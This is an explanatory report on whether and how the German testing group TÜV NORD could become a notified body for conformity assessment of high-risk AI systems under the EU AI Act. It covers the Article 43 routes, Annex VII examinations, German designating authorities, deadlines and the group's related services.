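# TÜV NORD and notified-body status under the EU AI Act

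## What does a notified body do under the AI Act, and which AI systems need one?

TÜV NORD is a German testing and certification group that has presented itself as a future independent examiner of AI systems under the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Providers of some AI systems may not sell them in the EU until an outside examiner called a "notified body" has approved them. Without notified-body status, a TÜV NORD company can advise and test, but it cannot issue the certificates the Act requires.

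A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments and notified to the European Commission. It is often a private company. The firm whose product it examines chooses and pays it, but its certificate has legal effect across the EU.

### High-risk systems and the CE marking

EU product safety law follows a common pattern. Legislators write general requirements, and European standardisation organisations turn them into technical detail. The manufacturer then demonstrates that its product meets the requirements, which is called conformity assessment. It affixes the letters CE and may sell the product in every member state. Once the Commission has published a reference to a technical standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard is a "harmonised standard", and a product that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements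 it covers. If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" with the same effect.

The AI Act applies this pattern to software. Its requirements cover areas such as risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They fall mainly on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name.

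The AI Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so most AI systems don't need one. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires third-party assessment of the product. A system can also be high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

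### The routes of Article 43

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) rewrote part of it in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the whole Act, shows the old and new wording side by side.

Under internal control, the procedure in Annex VI, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, and verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every area except biometrics, must use this procedure.

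Biometric systems, in point 1, get different treatment. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal control and examination by a notified body under Annex VII. It loses the choice, and must go to a notified body, in any of these situations:

- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- the provider has applied the harmonised standard only in part, or not at all;
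- common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them;
- the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the compulsory examination covers only the restricted part.

For the products in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside examiner if it follows harmonised standards. The manufacturer can still use that option, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to recital 20 of the Omnibus, a high-risk AI component therefore does not automatically oblige the manufacturer to bring in a notified body.

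### What happens in an Annex VII examination

The notified body examines both the provider's organisation and the AI system. The 2026 amendment left the text of Annex VII as it was.

The provider first submits an application that lists the AI systems concerned and documents its quality management system, the written procedures it follows to design, test and correct its products. These must cover monitoring a system once customers are using it. The notified body assesses whether the procedures satisfy Article 17 of the Act and gives a reasoned decision. If the provider later wants to change the procedures, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether the approval still holds.

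The notified body then examines the technical documentation. Where its task requires it, it receives full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It may ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It may request access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting every other reasonable means of checking conformity, and it must give reasons for the request. Smaller companies may submit their documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

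If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". If it fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again, and the notified body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data. A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system, and renewal requires a reassessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the certificate is still valid. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

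After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the provider periodically, may enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may run additional tests on systems it has certified. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. Providers can appeal against the notified body's decisions.

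### Four cases

Suppose a company sells face-recognition software to a private stadium operator, who uses it to spot banned visitors in the crowd. The software compares faces with a database without the visitors' active involvement, which makes it a remote biometric identification system under point 1 of Annex III. Annex III doesn't cover one-to-one verification, such as a phone confirming its owner's face. The software company, not the stadium operator, must ensure that the software is assessed. If the company has applied harmonised standards in full, it may assess the software itself or hire a notified body. If it has applied them only in part, it must hire a notified body.

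Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) reported in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the standards the Commission had requested for the Act were still pending. If they are still pending when the duties for Annex III systems begin in December 2027, and the Commission has not adopted common specifications, every new biometric system covered by Annex III will need a notified body. Once standards exist, providers can follow them and do the assessment themselves. Notified bodies may therefore have the most compulsory biometric work at the start and less later.

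If the same company sells the software to the police, the rules on when Annex VII applies stay the same, but the market surveillance authority responsible for law enforcement must carry out the examination instead of a commercial notified body. The same restriction applies to systems for immigration and asylum authorities and for EU institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees. TÜV NORD could not carry out these examinations even with full notified-body status.

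A tool that screens CVs and ranks job applicants falls under the employment area of Annex III. Although such a tool can harm applicants, its provider assesses it through internal control, whether or not harmonised standards exist. A testing company can offer a voluntary check, but its report does not replace the provider's own assessment and is not an Annex VII certificate. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to employment and the other Annex III areas that now use internal control. It can do so by delegated act, without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

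The last case is software that marks suspected tumours on medical scans. If it falls into Class IIa of the Medical Devices Regulation, whose classes run from I to III with rising risk, that regulation requires a notified body, so the software is also high-risk under the AI Act. The notified body for medical devices checks the AI requirements as part of its usual procedure, so the manufacturer does not need a separate examination. The body may do this for now under its existing status if the authorities have verified certain points about its independence and competence, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. An ordinary Class I device needs no third party, and AI inside it does not become high-risk through Annex I.

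### How far the compulsory work reaches

The European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the German text of the Omnibus, adds an Annex XIV that lists the types of AI system for which a state can designate a notified body. The list is narrow. It contains three biometric types (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition) and systems under eleven product laws. It has no entry for employment, education, credit scoring or critical infrastructure.

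The eleven product laws do not always require an outside examiner either. The table largely follows Jacobs and colleagues' map of procedures.

| Product law in Section A of Annex I | When a third party must examine the product |
|---|---|
| Lifts, cableways, gas appliances | Always |
| Medical devices | Class IIa and above, and some Class I devices; most custom-made devices are exempt |
| In vitro diagnostics | Class B and above, and sterile Class A devices |
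| Personal protective equipment | Categories II and III |
| Equipment for explosive atmospheres, pressure equipment | The more hazardous categories |
| Recreational craft | Depends on the type of craft and, in some cases, on the use of harmonised standards |
| Toys | Only if the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards |
| Radio equipment | Only for some requirements, such as use of the radio spectrum, and only without full use of harmonised standards |

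The Omnibus narrowed this field further. A product that needs third-party assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer makes its AI component high-risk. This probably removes much of the radio equipment. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance and does not affect safety does not count as a safety component.

For an industrial testing group, the largest change is that the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, where the AI Act's own assessment procedures do not apply. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to take effect in August 2028. That regulation already requires third-party assessment for machinery whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning. A testing company can still examine an intelligent robot, but it does so as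 a notified body for machinery.

Medical devices could also move out of Section A of Annex I. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to simplify the rules on medical devices, would also amend that annex. The Omnibus of July 2026 left both medical laws in Section A.

Article 43 does not apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act regulates them in a separate chapter, under the Commission's supervision. But products built on these models may need a notified body, which is why Annex XIV has technology codes for generative and "agentic" systems. Diagnostic software built on a language model, for example, may need one because of its medical purpose. A special rule covers biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or that form part of a very large online platform.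 The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment of these systems. The Commission entrusts the work to notified bodies, which act in its name and receive their fee directly from the provider.

### The dispute over relying on product law

For Annex I systems, laws that mostly predate the AI Act determine both whether an AI component is high-risk and how an examiner should assess it. Jacobs and three colleagues consider this a serious flaw. All four work at DAkkS, the German national accreditation body, but write in their own name. Because DAkkS accredits examiners, they have relevant expertise but may also favour outside examination.

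They argue that a product's traditional risk class is a poor guide to the risk that AI adds. A device that was harmless enough to need no third-party assessment may become more dangerous once a learning system controls a safety function, but its classification stays the same. Their strongest example is custom-made medical devices. Software made to order for one patient's treatment can belong to Class III, where an error may kill, and still need no third-party assessment unless the device is an implant. The AI in it is then not classed as high-risk under Annex I and avoids every requirement that the Act attaches to that status.

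Their second argument is about method. Many older procedures consist of examining a sample product or checking individual units. Jacobs and colleagues consider a single inspection inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, because a feedback loop may make the system more biased after the examiner has left. It then matters how the provider's organisation notices and corrects such drift, and whether someone keeps checking that it does. Annex VII covers both, but the original Article 43(3) did not apply its audit of the quality management system to Annex I products. The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus would have added that audit but dropped the rules on examining documentation and testing, so in some cases an examiner could have approved the organisation without testing the system.

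The final Omnibus resolves most of this second complaint. Under the new Article 43(3), the assessment of an Annex I product includes the quality management system, the rules on access to data and models, the examiner's power to test, and surveillance after approval. The article by Jacobs and colleagues passed review in March 2026, before legislators agreed on that wording.

There is a good case for building on product law. Otherwise, a medical device maker would face two examiners and two sets of files for one product, which the Commission had aimed to avoid since its 2020 white paper on AI. The product laws and the AI Act mostly share a legal framework, so their procedures fit together, and the examiner who judges the AI also understands the device it is part of. Jacobs and colleagues themselves found that the older laws' competence standards for examiners are well suited to AI work.

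Their complaint about classification still applies. The amended Article 6 still makes high-risk status depend on what each product law requires. The Omnibus adds no safeguard for custom-made devices, and its narrower definition of a safety component removes more systems from the high-risk class.

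## How does a German testing company become a notified body, and by when?

A company that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it has its seat. The authority assesses the company, designates it and notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. Articles 28 to 39 of the AI Act govern this procedure and have applied since 2 August 2025. Germany did not settle which of its authorities are responsible until July 2026.

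### The application

Under Article 29, the applicant describes the assessments it intends to carry out, the procedures it will follow and the types of AI system for which it claims competence. It specifies these types with the codes in Annex XIV. The Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) provides for two kinds of code that can be combined. A "vertical" code stands for a product law or a biometric use, and a "horizontal" code for the underlying technology.

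For example, to examine face-recognition software, a testing company would need approval for code AIB 0201, which covers remote biometric identification, and presumably AIH 0204, which covers systems that process images and video. If the software runs on a general-purpose model, the company would presumably need AIH 0301 too. An authority can therefore approve a company for conventional image recognition but not for generative AI. To widen its scope later, a company must go through application and notification again.

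The applicant also attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Accreditation is a formal finding by a national accreditation body, DAkkS in Germany, that the company meets the requirements of Article 31. The Act does not require accreditation, but a company without a certificate must supply all the documents the authority needs to verify and monitor its compliance. Accreditation alone does not make a company a notified body, because only the notifying authority can designate it.

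### What Article 31 requires

In Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended Act, Article 31 runs to twelve paragraphs. These are the main requirements:

- The notified body must be a legal person established under the law of a member state.
- It must be independent of the provider whose system it examines, of that provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. It may still use such a system itself if its operations require it.
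- The body, its top management and its assessment staff may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent companies that do.
- They may not do anything that might compromise their judgement or integrity in the assessments the designation covers. The article mentions consultancy in particular.
- The body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI system, the data involved and the Act's requirements.
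- Its staff must keep what they learn secret, except from the notifying authority, and its confidentiality procedures must extend to subsidiaries and subcontractors.
- It must carry liability insurance, unless the member state assumes the liability or is itself responsible for the assessment.

The consultancy rule matters most for groups that sell both advice and certificates. The ban covers the notified body, its top management and its assessment staff, but does not mention sister companies. A group could therefore argue that one of its companies may advise while another certifies. The Act has no more precise rule on this, but it requires the notified body to safeguard impartiality throughout its organisation. An authority might well object if the two companies shared managers or worked on the same AI system for the same customer.

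A notified body may pass specific tasks to a subsidiary or subcontractor if the provider agrees. It must ensure that the other company also meets the requirements of Article 31, inform the notifying authority and take full responsibility for the work. It must also publish a list of its subsidiaries, and keep records of a subcontractor's qualifications and work available for five years after the subcontract ends. It cannot rely entirely on outside expertise, because Article 31 requires enough in-house competence to judge outsiders' work.

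### Assessment, notification and objections

The Act requires the notifying authority to have different officials assess a company and decide on its notification. It also bars the authority from selling assessments or consultancy. A member state may leave the assessment and later monitoring to its national accreditation body.

If the company passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states through an electronic tool. The notification sets out the company's activities and procedures, the types of AI system involved, and proof of competence. The company must then wait while the Commission and the other states decide whether to object. They have two weeks if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, or two months if it rests on other documents. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the member state and the company, then decides whether the authorisation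 is justified.

The objection period is the last step, after the national authority's own assessment. Articles 29 and 30 do not limit how long that assessment may take, so an applicant cannot tell from the Act when it will get a decision.

Once a body has its status, the Commission gives it an identification number and adds the body to a public list that shows the activities it may perform. The Commission keeps lists of this kind in the NANDO database. A body that already has a number under another EU law keeps it. The list does not show pending applications, so a company that is not on it may still have applied.

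### Monitoring and loss of the designation

The notifying authority continues to monitor the body. If it has good reason to think that the body no longer meets Article 31 or is neglecting its duties, it must investigate without delay and hear the body's views. If it confirms a failure, it restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is, and the body must inform the providers concerned within ten days. The Commission can also investigate, and it can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself if it finds that the body falls short and the member state fails to act.

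Providers can keep some certificates after the body loses its designation. The authority must have the body suspend or withdraw any certificate that it should not have issued. After a withdrawal of the designation, the other certificates remain valid for nine months if the national authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems pose no risk, and if another notified body takes responsibility at once and completes its own assessment within twelve months. The national authority can extend the nine months in steps of three months, by up to twelve months in total. A body that plans to stop this work must give at least a year's notice.

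### The route for existing notified bodies

Many testing companies are already notified bodies under the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as the Medical Devices Regulation. The new Article 43(3) lets them assess AI in those products for an interim period, according to the online edition of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. An authority must already have checked four points of Article 31 as part of their existing notification: independence, the ban on involvement and conflicting consultancy, professional competence, and sufficient in-house staff. They must apply under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

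It is unclear whether this interim power continues after that date. Recital 18 of the Omnibus describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it six months before manufacturers' duties for Annex I products begin on 2 August 2028. Article 43(3) sets only the deadline for applying and does not mention pending applications, so a body that applied in time could perhaps continue until the authority decides. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, which favours the reading based on the article. A cautious company would still try to be designated before August 2028.

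The Omnibus also lets a company submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, and undergo one assessment for both, provided that the product law offers such a procedure. Recital 17 cites the two medical device regulations as examples of where this could apply, but the Omnibus amended neither, so the option depends on what those regulations contain. Even without this option, a company can reuse documents and certificates from its existing designations. A company designated under several product laws has to apply only once, and its AI Act designation then applies to all of them.

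None of this allows a company to examine the biometric systems in Annex III, for which it needs a designation under the AI Act from the start.

### Who decides in Germany

The AI Act required every member state to name a notifying authority by 2 August 2025, and Germany was almost a year late. An earlier bill did not pass in the previous legislative period, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The cabinet adopted a new draft on 11 February 2026, partly to avoid infringement proceedings by the Commission. The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, consented on 10 July, according to *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The law's main part, known as KI-MIG, has been in force since 29 July 2026.

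Under § 3 of KI-MIG (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the authorities that already designate notified bodies under a product law also do so for AI in products covered by that law. KI-MIG does not create a central notifying authority. The bodies that already assess and monitor the testing companies continue to do so. For cableways, the federal states choose the notifying authority.

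Biometric systems had no such structure, so the law divides the work between two bodies. DAkkS assesses and monitors the companies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) designates and notifies them until Germany names its market surveillance authority under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products. That authority then takes over from the BSI. § 3 limits the BSI's role to the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, although Simmons & Simmons describe it as responsible for high-risk AI systems in general.

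The Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency) is Germany's central authority for the AI Act, but it has only a small part in designation. Its main job is market surveillance, which means policing AI systems on the market. *Notification*, its page about the procedure, identifies it as the notifying authority for radio equipment. The agency also runs a coordination centre that advises the notifying authorities and DAkkS on complex decisions when asked and works towards uniform answers to shared legal questions.

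A company that wants to examine both medical software and face recognition may therefore have to deal with two notifying authorities and two sets of assessors. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) defended the divided approach when the law took effect, saying that it puts the authority with the most relevant expertise in charge and lets companies keep the contacts they know. Simmons & Simmons object that the law has no binding way to resolve conflicts if authorities interpret the Act differently. Their criticism concerns oversight as a whole, but it applies equally when two authorities judge the same company's independence.

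An authority that approves a company grants it the power to carry out assessments. The authority may attach conditions, set a time limit or reserve the right to revoke the power. It must make the grant conditional on the Commission and the other member states raising no objections. A notified body that withholds information Article 45 requires it to give the authority or other notified bodies can be fined up to €50,000, while the AI Act itself sets the larger fines.

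A company can legally apply now, because the European procedure is in force and each type of system has a responsible German authority. It is less clear whether those authorities are already processing applications. Neither Section 3 of KI-MIG nor the Bundesnetzagentur's announcement of 29 July mentions an opening date, form or fee.

### The timetable and the delay

The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*, a guide to member states' duties, gives the original dates for notified bodies and product rules. The Omnibus postponed the duties of AI providers but not the rules on designating notified bodies.

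| Date | What applies or happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 28 to 39 apply; deadline for member states to name a notifying authority |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force; the interim power of existing notified bodies begins |
| 29 July 2026 | KI-MIG enters into force in Germany |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Original start of the duties for Annex I systems |
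| 2 December 2027 | New start for Annex III systems, including biometrics |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for Annex I systems |

According to recitals 2 and 40 of the Omnibus, lawmakers postponed the original date because technical standards, common specifications, guidance, national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late. They concluded that keeping the date would have raised companies' costs without justification. Germany's own law is an example of the delays, as it took effect only four days before the original date.

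If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant start date, it can keep selling identical units without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch products before the start date, which may reduce the initial workload for notified bodies.

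### Will designation be fast enough?

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, has warned that designation may be too slow. Its members would benefit from a short procedure, but the concern is reasonable because the Act sets no deadline for the national assessment. If an existing notified body applies on the last permitted day, 28 January 2028, about six months remain before the Annex I duties begin. Without an accreditation certificate, the objection period takes up two of those months.

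The Omnibus eases the pressure by giving providers of Annex III systems 16 more months, providers of Annex I systems another year, and existing bodies the interim power. The single application should also save some duplicate work, but lawmakers did not set a time limit for the authorities.

The deadline is tightest for biometric testing, because the interim power does not cover it. For a company to start work on 2 December 2027, the BSI or its successor must notify it by about 18 November if it is accredited, and by about 2 October if it is not. Even then, the company would start its first examinations on the day providers need their certificates. If no notified body is ready and harmonised standards and common specifications are still missing, a provider normally cannot put a new commercial biometric system from Annex III on the market.

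## What has TÜV NORD said and done to prepare?

TÜV NORD is not known to have said publicly that it has applied for notified-body status under the AI Act, or that it intends to. Such a statement may still exist, for instance on the website of TÜVIT, the group company that tests IT security and AI. Two TÜVIT experts have presented their company as a possible examiner of high-risk systems, and the group's chief executive has talked about developing test methods. The group has also developed several AI services, but it can sell all of them without being designated a notified body.

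### Statements by experts and the chief executive

TÜV NORD's first relevant statement dates from 25 January 2024, when the Act was still a draft. In *Taming AI* (2024), an interview for the group's online magazine, Vasilios Danos of TÜVIT said that "an independent third party like TÜViT" might have to validate the robustness and security of high-risk systems. His colleague Thora Markert similarly said on 31 July 2025, in TÜV NORD's *More transparency* (2025), that providers would have to let independent third parties like TÜVIT test their systems "if necessary".

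Neither used the term "notified body". Both were explaining a new law to a general audience, and a passing mention of their employer suggests that TÜVIT would like the work, not that it has decided to seek designation.

Their examples also make the compulsory work look larger than it is. Danos mentioned software that scans job applications, critical infrastructure and industrial robots. Providers of the first two assess their systems themselves, and robots have since moved to machinery law. Markert mentioned border control and asylum procedures, where a commercial notified body has no role. Of the uses they listed for the Act's first high-risk stage, only biometrics could bring TÜVIT compulsory work.

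Dirk Stenkamp, the chief executive, spoke about AI at the group's annual press conference in Hanover in 2024. According to heise online's *TÜV Nord develops test methods for AI and LLMs*, he wanted the group to be a pioneer in AI testing methods. The article lists faults such tests should find, including one-sided training, safeguards that users can get around and weaknesses that attackers can exploit. No single test covers all of these. Some problems, such as instructions that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, had no reliable remedy, so a tester could only grade a system and rule out certain uses.

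Stenkamp also called AI a "marketing hype" that would not last, and said the size of the real market remained to be seen. That view gives a chief executive a reason to wait before paying for a designation. But he said this about two years before Germany settled which authorities would handle applications, and he may think differently now.

TÜV NORD's lobbying does not reveal a plan either. Companies that lobby the German parliament or government must list the legislation they want to influence. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), TÜV NORD's entry of 29 June 2026, lists seven projects on subjects from green steel to driving tests, and none concerns the AI Act. In one, the group asks for testing organisations to be allowed to act as notified bodies in defence procurement, so it does lobby openly for notified-body work in another field.

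The group may leave lobbying on the AI Act to the TÜV-Verband, the association of TÜV companies to which it belongs. The association lobbies for independent tests and notified bodies to have a strong role under the Act, according to the Lobbyregister's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2026). TÜV Rheinland, a competing TÜV company, has nevertheless registered its own project with the same aims in the Lobbyregister.

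### Which company would apply?

A notified body must be a legal person, so the TÜV NORD group cannot become one. The parent, TÜV NORD AG in Hanover, is a holding company. Its audited accounts and management report for 2025 (*Konzernabschluss, Konzernlagebericht und Bestätigungsvermerk*) cover 96 companies, 44 of them in Germany. Together they had an average of 15,582 employees and revenue of €1,794.7 million, 6% more than in 2024. Six business units brought in all of the revenue except €4.9 million from administration.

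| Business unit | Revenue in 2025 (€ million) | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 697.0 | Vehicle inspections, driving tests |
| Industry | 388.5 | Testing and inspection of products and plants |
| Energy & Resources | 267.1 | Energy, infrastructure and mining services |
| Certification | 224.2 | Audits and certificates for organisations, staff and products |
| Digital & Semiconductor | 116.3 | IT security, testing of electronic components |
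| People & Empowerment | 96.7 | Training, consulting, occupational health |

The two obvious candidates for notified-body status are TÜVIT and TÜV NORD CERT, a certification company in Essen. TÜVIT has the AI testers, and the group's experts have named it in public. Its work appears to belong to Digital & Semiconductor, the group's second-smallest unit, which also earns money from spacecraft components. TÜV NORD CERT issues certificates, which is the other half of a notified body's work. The group has not publicly said which would apply.

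Germany divides designation by type of system, so TÜVIT could apply for biometrics and TÜV NORD CERT for AI in regulated products. Alternatively, one company could hold the designation and subcontract some tests to the other.

At least one company in the group is already a notified body. TÜV NORD Scandinavia (2025), a Swedish subsidiary that examines medical devices, has had this status under the Medical Devices Regulation since March 2024. It may therefore already be able to examine AI in such devices under the interim power for existing notified bodies. To be designated under the AI Act, it would have to apply in Sweden, where it has its seat. German companies in the group may have the same interim option wherever they hold designations under product law.

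On 19 June 2025, the Swedish company announced that it was applying for a second designation, under the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers products such as blood tests. Sweden had no notified body for these products, so manufacturers had to go abroad, and the company advertised that it could become the country's first. A German TÜV NORD company that had applied under the AI Act would have a similar reason to tell customers early.

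The group's silence is therefore only slight evidence that it had not applied. One subsidiary's announcement does not establish a group policy, and a company that expects a long assessment or fears a refusal may prefer to keep quiet. Germany's implementing law had also been in force for only about four months by early December 2026.

### Test methods and TÜV AI.Lab

TÜV NORD's longest-running joint effort to prepare is TÜV AI.Lab, which it founded in October 2023 with TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen. TÜV SÜD describes it as an independent joint venture. Stenkamp said in 2024 that the group was using the Berlin laboratory to advance methods and standards for testing AI, especially where safety is at stake.

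This work addresses a gap in AI testing. Danos pointed out in 2024 that testers could not rely on established tools or best practices as they could with conventional software. A notified body needs test methods that it can defend to the provider and the authority.

But the laboratory is a separate company, so any designation it obtained would not apply to TÜV NORD. Its staff also could not replace the in-house experts that a notified body needs. The other owners presumably have access to the same methods, so the laboratory helps TÜV NORD enter the field more than it gives it an advantage over them.

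Danos said in the same interview that he and his team at TÜVIT had worked on tests of AI systems for "quite a few years", and that TÜV NORD had representatives on the committees working out the Act's requirements for particular fields. He did not say how many tests they had done, name any customers or describe a method. His account makes it plausible that TÜVIT has the staff to support an application, but an authority would want to see procedures, qualifications and results for each type of system the application covers.

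### The ISO/IEC 42001 accreditations

Representatives of the British and Dutch accreditation bodies, UKAS and RvA, came to Essen on 30 January 2026 to present Stenkamp with the group's accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages its AI. TÜV NORD called them a milestone and plans to certify companies worldwide. Andrew Fletcher of UKAS said the group was among the first to obtain the British accreditation for this standard.

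An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company has assigned responsibilities for its AI and follows suitable procedures, for example to assess risks. This is similar to the audit of a provider's quality management system, which is one part of an Annex VII examination. Staff who have done ISO/IEC 42001 audits would therefore bring relevant experience to a notified body.

The accreditations would not show that their holders can examine the AI system itself, including its training data and test results. TÜV NORD tells customers on its AI page that the certificate does not replace any conformity assessment an individual system may need. The accreditations would not shorten the procedure in Germany either, because they cover auditing management systems, and only an accreditation against Article 31 brings the shorter objection period. UKAS is also not the accreditation body of an EU member state.

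Wolfgang Wielputz, who heads the Certification unit, mentioned DAkkS as one of the accreditation bodies the group works with. DAkkS will assess German applicants for biometric testing, but Wielputz did not say that the group had asked it for an AI Act assessment.

### The joint certification programme

On 26 November 2026 the heads of the TÜV organisations launched a joint certification programme for AI at a conference in Berlin. The programme is due to start regular operation in 2027, according to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. TÜV NORD presumably takes part, since it belongs to the association and co-owns TÜV AI.Lab, which developed the procedures.

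Customers can choose among three certificates, as Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, explains:

- The AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk class.
- For AI Risk Coverage, examiners assess the specific risks of a system's use, and check in documents and on site how the provider limits them.
- AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system copes with unexpected inputs.

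The second and third certificates are the closest TÜV NORD is known to have come to the work of a notified body. Like Annex VII, they combine documents, visits and technical tests, so examiners who take part will practise the skills they would need for that work. But the TÜV organisations wrote the criteria themselves, the certificates are voluntary, and passing does not give an AI system the right to carry the CE marking.

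The pilot had three partners: the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege, from the care sector. The association declared the pilot a success, and Hesse reports that its lessons are to go into the final criteria. Three cases can reveal gaps in a procedure, but they are too few to show that different examiners would reach the same verdict on the same system. That consistency matters when several TÜV companies issue the same certificate. The police are also an odd test case for compulsory assessments, since commercial notified bodies are not allowed to examine police biometric systems.

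The association cites a survey by the polling company forsa of 1,009 people aged 16 or over as evidence of demand. In the survey, 90% saw risks in AI that nobody can yet assess, and 73% considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. When asked whom they would trust most to test safety, 55% chose independent testing organisations and 6% chose the manufacturers.

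The survey was the TÜV organisations' own, and its results suit them. Even if the results are accurate, they show what the public would like, whereas AI providers pay for the certificates. A provider will buy one if customers ask for it or if it makes a sale easier, and the survey did not test either. A law that makes examination compulsory removes the uncertainty about whether providers will buy, so notified-body status could still be worth having alongside a successful voluntary programme.

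### Spending and the effect of the delay

TÜV NORD is not known to have disclosed what it spends on AI testing. Its 2025 accounts show group-wide investment of €41.6 million, excluding acquisitions, down from €88.1 million the year before. The money went mainly into the group's own TÜV stations, test equipment and IT. The group spent another €14.4 million on employee training in all subjects. Neither amount is a good guide to what an application would cost, because the main cost of becoming a notified body is probably specialists' salaries, which are included in the group's personnel expenses of €978 million.

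In its management report, TÜV NORD lists a threatened slowdown in implementing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 directive on network security and AI Act among the risks for Digital & Semiconductor. It warns that customers could postpone projects and become less willing to invest in the short and medium term.

The board completed the accounts on 27 February 2026. Five months later the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, so that part of the warning has come true. It is unknown whether customers cancelled or delayed orders. Despite the risk, the unit expected its revenue to grow by 8% to 12% in 2026. Weak business in cybersecurity projects helped push its 2025 profit below the forecast, but the report does not link this to the AI Act.

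Elsewhere in the same report, the group treats AI regulation as an opportunity. Its Industry unit expects new business from tighter rules on new technologies and lists the abolition of compulsory tests among its main risks. TÜV NORD clearly expects the AI Act to bring in revenue, but much of that could come from advice, training and voluntary tests, so the warning is not evidence that it had budgeted for notified-body work.

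### Advice and certificates from one group

Those other sources of revenue could complicate an application. TÜV NORD offers AI testing, certification and consulting on one page, and promises to help organisations align their AI governance with the Act. Its academy sells a course for "AI specialists" on implementing the Act and has announced another for AI auditors, according to a TÜV NORD course overview. Participants in one workshop at an AI summit were to receive a roadmap for introducing AI in line with the rules, according to the TÜV NORD programme.

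Courses that anyone can book raise the least concern about conflicts of interest, because a teacher who explains the AI Act has no stake in whether a particular product passes. The conflict arises when a company advises a provider on the provider's system and then has to assess that system, because failing it would also discredit the company's advice.

Conflicting consultancy is a bigger problem for TÜVIT's candidacy than for TÜV NORD CERT's. In the 2025 interview, Markert said that "we" help companies find out how far the Act affects them and which requirements they must meet. She works at TÜVIT, so the company she presented as an independent tester apparently also gives advice. If TÜVIT became a notified body, it would have to give up any conflicting consultancy. TÜV NORD CERT could more easily argue that the advice comes from a different company.

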